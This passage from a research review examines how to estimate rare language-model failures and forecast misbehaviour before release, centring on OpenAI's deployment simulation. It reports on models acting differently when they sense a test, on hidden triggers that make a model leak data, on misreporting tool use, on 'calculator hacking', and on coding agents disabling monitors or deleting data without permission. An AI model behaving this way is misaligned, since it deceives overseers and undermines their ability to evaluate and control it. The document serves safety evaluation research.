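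Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) later used the same benchmark and showed that this ranking depended on the scoring. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often failed to find any triggering input, so its estimate was zero. ARC had adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which could turn these zeros into positive numbers, but an evaluator in practice wouldn't know the true probabilities.

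Parulekar and Liu also tried multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be reached through six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the algorithm keeps the activations closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them, and measures how many reach the next step. Multilevel splitting usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, ARC's activation extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias.

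More recently, Angell and colleagues extended importance sampling from single tokens to whole answers. They created an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sampled answers from it, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, 10,000 answers are too few to confirm probabilities far below 1 in 10,000, so this check provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for such rare failures.

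In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by adjusting a copy of the model's weights until the event becomes common, while penalising changes that would make the importance weights unstable. They checked the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities, as low as 1 in a billion, they had estimated independently. For one type of event with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling, including the computation for training. These tests used two small models, and many of the events were simple, such as whether certain tokens appeared.

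They also tested the approach from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which reaches rare outputs through a chain of small changes to sampled text. It never found events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. Another alternative, the method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), can reuse its samples if the evaluator later changes the definition of failure. Importance sampling may not allow this, because it concentrates its samples on the failure as originally defined.

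Most of these methods need access to the model's weights or internal activations. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used multilevel splitting with only prompts and answers, so they could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. Answer length suits the method because it has intermediate levels, unlike a failure that either happens or doesn't. But the prompts came from a formula that turns random numbers into tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the results don't estimate how often such long answers would occur in real use.

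### Tail shape and unrepresentative samples

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that the tail stays straight well beyond the sample. If very high scores are more common than the line implies, the forecast will be too low. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used the method to forecast the highest probability, across real user prompts marked as toxic, that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, extrapolating only about eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, gave a forecast that was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

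Jones and colleagues found more overestimates than underestimates, and Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis helps explain why. Random variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high, while the shape of the tail can make it too high or too low. A developer therefore can't assume that the forecast includes a safety margin.

The sample must also come from the distribution the system will face in deployment. Jones and colleagues always drew their samples and simulated deployments from the same source, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different extremes. A sample that closely matches overall traffic can therefore give a poor forecast of the worst failures.

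Rewording a harmful request can change the estimated chance of a harmful answer, even when the rewording isn't meant to defeat safeguards. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword requests in this way, and for one request to Phi-4 the estimate rose from less than 1 in a million to 19%. They then used 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. But this was a fairly easy test, because the random split put different wordings of the same requests in both groups and the forecast extended only to about twice as many queries.

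### Hidden triggers

A failure that depends on a specific trigger may not show up in the sample. Suppose an assistant leaks customer data whenever a message contains a certain product code, which appears in one message in a million, and otherwise behaves exactly like a safe assistant. A random sample of 3,000 messages has a 99.7% chance of not containing the code. If the code is absent, the ten highest scores and the forecast will be the same for both assistants, yet the unsafe one would leak data about 2,500 times a day if it received 2.5 billion messages a day.

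Importance sampling can help if the evaluator suspects that product codes trigger the leak, or if similar codes make a leak slightly more likely, since a search algorithm can then work towards the exact code. If only the exact code has any effect, the algorithm does no better than random guessing.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They trained a small model to protect a password, using a mix of common attacks and rare, more effective ones that small samples usually missed. Training the model on the forecast's error reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But the training data included the rare attacks, so this result is not evidence that the method would work for a trigger nobody has thought of.

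ARC is particularly concerned about a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. Its researchers think activation extrapolation might help because it doesn't require finding the trigger. They compare the problem to a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled code. It is practically impossible to find an input that produces a particular code, but easy to estimate the code's probability by treating the outputs as random. ARC's method is an early proof of concept, and the experiments did not include hidden triggers.

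The failure rate in ordinary use may be the wrong thing to estimate when someone has planted a trigger. A random string of 12 lowercase letters has about a 1 in 95 million billion chance of matching a particular password, so ordinary users would almost never enter it by accident, but anyone who knows the password can cause the failure on the first try.

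## Pre-release forecasts checked against real deployment

Much of the misbehaviour that chatbot users encounter is far more common than one in a million, so a developer with enough old conversations can forecast it by sampling them at random. This is a simple strategy, which Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call deployment simulation. OpenAI has used it for several models and compared some of the forecasts with what happened after release.

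### How deployment simulation works

To forecast a new model's behaviour, the developer takes these steps:

1. Draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and add any to the list of categories to track.
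5. Fix the instructions for an automated grader in each category, and count the replies it flags.
6. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies.

If a grader flags 20 of 200,000 simulated replies for harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. The old model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation, so the simulation shows only how the new model writes the next one.

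The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Of the 20 categories, eleven covered disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine covered deceptive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading.

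The forecasts by Williams and colleagues exclude business customers, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

### Preregistration and later corrections

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By then the model was in use, but they did not look at its real rates until the next day.

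After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts. The other was that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The table shows how often the simulation beat each rival method, with the probability (p) of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if neither method were better.

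| Version of the forecasts | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before release | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| Revised after release, before seeing the results | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the results | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not significantly beat either rival. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the final 0.047 as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

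### Difficult prompts as predictors

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are prompts that had already made a model misbehave, and they cover nine categories of disallowed content. The simplest way to forecast with them is to check whether a new model fails on more or fewer of them than the old one did. This method and the simulation were compared over three changes of model, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of these, the rate of disallowed content in real deployment rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

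Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show a change, and the study counted each tie as a miss. Without extremism, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the prompts seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight. Simulation therefore seems better at predicting the direction of large changes, but the gap between 92% and 54% depends on a few cases.

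To convert failure rates on difficult prompts into forecasts of real rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category relating the logarithms of the two rates, using data from the three earlier models. Each line has two parameters estimated from only three observations, so it is sensitive to noise. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, so the forecast was 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. For extremism, the forecast was 0.1 and the real rate was 4.6.

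Reusing GPT-5.2's real rate as the forecast would have been more accurate than the fitted line in five of the nine categories, and would have avoided the miss on non-violent wrongdoing.

### Predicting no change

The no-change forecast assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It needs no queries to the new model, only a record of the old model's rates. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

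| Category | Real rate | Simulation | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 |

The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If a grader flags K of N real replies and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's score is

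−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N,

where lower is better. This score gives common behaviours much more weight. Forecasting half the true rate costs about a hundred times as much for a behaviour that occurs 200 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs twice.

The average therefore depends on a few categories. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have come out ahead. That category may also be unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, suggests that removing personal details from conversations may make the grader flag fabrications that aren't there. With a final p-value of 0.66, the study did not show an advantage for simulation, but it also did not show that the two methods are equally good.

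Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This doesn't show that the simulation is better than the no-change forecast, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that roughly preserves their order will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

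The no-change forecast is wrong by however much the rate changes, while the simulation's error depends mainly on how realistic the simulation is. Since the simulation is typically off by a factor of 1.5, it should be worth using for behaviours whose rates change by more than that. The results fit this explanation. The simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only three of the nine more stable ones.

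The same pattern appears between releases. The next table shows average errors (geometric means) calculated from the published rates for the nine categories of disallowed content. An error of 2 means the forecast was double or half the real rate.

| New model | Simulation | No change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The simulation did much better for GPT-5.1, when rates changed most, and worse for GPT-5.2, when they changed least. For GPT-5.2 it greatly underestimated some harms, including self-harm, which it forecast at 1.3 per 100,000 when the real rate was 5.0.

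The cruder estimate is more accurate when the extra information adds more error than it removes, as with the pooled failure rate in the earlier example. Here, that happened when rates were stable.

However, the evaluator has to choose a method before knowing which rates will change. The comparison on the 11 changed categories relies on hindsight, because it includes only those where the no-change forecast was off by a factor of at least 1.5. A fairer test is whether the simulation beats the no-change forecast when it predicts a large change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast differed from the old rate by a factor of about two or more in six categories. It was closer than the old rate to the real rate in three of them (lying about tools, needless requests for confirmation, and evaluation awareness) and further away in the other three (fabricated facts, calculator hacking, and claims of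 real-world experience).

Sample size is also a problem, because detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per 100,000 with 80% probability takes about 390,000 conversations for each model. At GPT-5.4's rates, a team with 3,000 queries could expect about ten cases of fabricated facts and only one of hate. For most of these categories, such a team would do better to start from the old rate, if it has one, and use its queries to test the few behaviours it has reason to think have changed.

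### Sources of error

In "calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Such a miss could have two causes. The old conversations might differ from the new ones, or the simulation might run the model under conditions unlike those of the real product. To separate them, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The ratio of forecast to real rate is then the product of two ratios:

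forecast/real rate = (simulation on old conversations/simulation on new conversations) × (simulation on new conversations/real rate).

The first ratio reflects the change in conversations, and the second reflects the realism of the test environment. If one is 2 and the other is ½, the errors cancel and the forecast is right by luck.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly realistic environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's. They have since corrected this.

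Conversations a few months old were still a fairly good guide, which is encouraging for a developer unsure of its future users. But the four models were closely related and used in the same product. A launch in a new market or with new tools could change the conversations much more.

Recent conversations may be the best to forecast from. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one release than between releases. OpenAI had also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so users may not have caused all of this variation.

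An evaluator can reduce some environmental error by simulating both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and comparing the results. In the simulation using GPT-5.2's own conversations, its harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, compared with a real rate of 56.0. The simulation of GPT-5.4 should have a similar error, so the errors largely cancel when the evaluator predicts only whether the rate will rise or fall.

The simulation can also reveal new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before release, although they ran the search afterwards. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

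A search of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of behaviour. A behaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies would appear about 20 times in such a sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The result is therefore evidence against any new behaviour at least that common, provided that the search always catches a behaviour that appears ten times or more.

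### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's private conversations, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to the release of their conversations. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models write the final reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models misbehaved less in 64% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

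*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling in a problem's rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one, even though the conversations are older than the behaviour.

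Sheahan and Carroll report forecast errors about 37 times as large for six categories involving tool use or long tasks as for the others. The average error across all eight misalignment categories, which include these six, was a factor of only 3.6, so the larger figure probably reflects a few extreme errors or a different way of averaging. The old chats contain few tasks that are long or involve tools. About two-thirds have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

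Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The increase was largest for concealed uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four laboratories, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models in both rankings, the order almost matched that from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios (a rank correlation of 0.97). They are unsure why. The WildChat test may measure a general tendency that also matters in high-stakes situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures. Replacing the judge with OpenAI's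 o3 hardly changed the order, but OpenAI made both judges, so both could favour its models.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and OpenAI acknowledges that this has already affected alignment evaluation results. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.1%, and adding more tests of the same kind won't correct the underestimate.

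Simulated conversations should be harder to recognise as tests because real people wrote the user messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by having separate copies of the model classify complete transcripts as real use or tests. They also measured how often the model's reasoning mentioned oversight, such as how someone might grade it.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as tests | Reasoning mentions oversight |
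|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Traditional evaluations | 99–100% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional evaluations ranged from coding and mathematics benchmarks to tests for scheming. They were usually recognisable as tests from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

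A reply under Williams and colleagues' forum post suggests why simulated conversations seemed slightly less test-like than real ones. Unexpected events, such as a tool returning an error, can make a model suspicious, and they may be rarer in a simulation that doesn't imitate tools.

These results show that GPT-5.2 could hardly tell simulated conversations from real ones. A more capable model might notice clues that GPT-5.2 missed.

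### Simulating coding agents

An agent that edits files and sends network requests is harder to simulate than a chatbot. If the developer gives an unreleased model real tools, the model could delete data or leak secrets during the test. If the tools are simulated, the model may detect that its environment is fake.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. They then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge was wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

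OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later use of this approach. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

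But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of its continuations, versus 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. The judge also chose Astra's simulated session as the real one only 42.6% of the time. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had expressed suspicion of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This exclusion catches only suspicion that appears in a model's reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning reveals.

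Simulation may still arouse less suspicion than invented scenarios. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41–51% of Apollo's tests, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The simulation figures come from different tasks than Apollo's, so the comparison is only rough.

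### Use in later releases

In the GPT-5.5 system card in April 2026, OpenAI called the method experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that simulations of GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations had a median error of a factor of 1.2. This figure measures how realistic the test environment is and excludes error from changes in what users ask.

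For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared two simulations, as in the harassment example. It forecast that the overall amount of disallowed content would stay about the same, but that sexual content would rise by 40% and harmful mental health replies would fall by roughly 40%. It treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. At that threshold, ten comparisons give one false alarm on average, and OpenAI did not correct for this.

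OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. GPT-5.4 therefore appears to be the only release for which anyone has registered such forecasts and published a full comparison with real rates. It seems that no independent researchers have replicated the study and no other laboratory has published its own. OpenAI's staff designed the method, ran it on OpenAI's models and judged the replies with another OpenAI model. Outsiders can't repeat the main comparison without the private data.

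### Limits of the forecasts

The "real" rates count only what an automated grader flags. Suppose 10 replies in 100,000 are harmful, and the grader flags them along with 10 harmless ones. If the number of harmful replies doubles, the measured rate rises from 20 to 30 per 100,000, a factor of only 1.5. Using the same grader before and after release can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are, because both figures include the same false alarms.

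Writing only one new reply also misses problems that build up over a conversation, such as a model gradually encouraging a user's delusion. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, which is a reason to keep the simpler single-reply method for the categories in the study. Harms that develop slowly may still need a separate test.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI therefore continues to use red-teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe harms, and Williams and colleagues suggest that importance sampling could extend the simulation to rarer failures.

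Old conversations also contain few examples of tasks that only a new model can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on problems for long periods. During limited internal use, it failed in new ways that the company's pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access.
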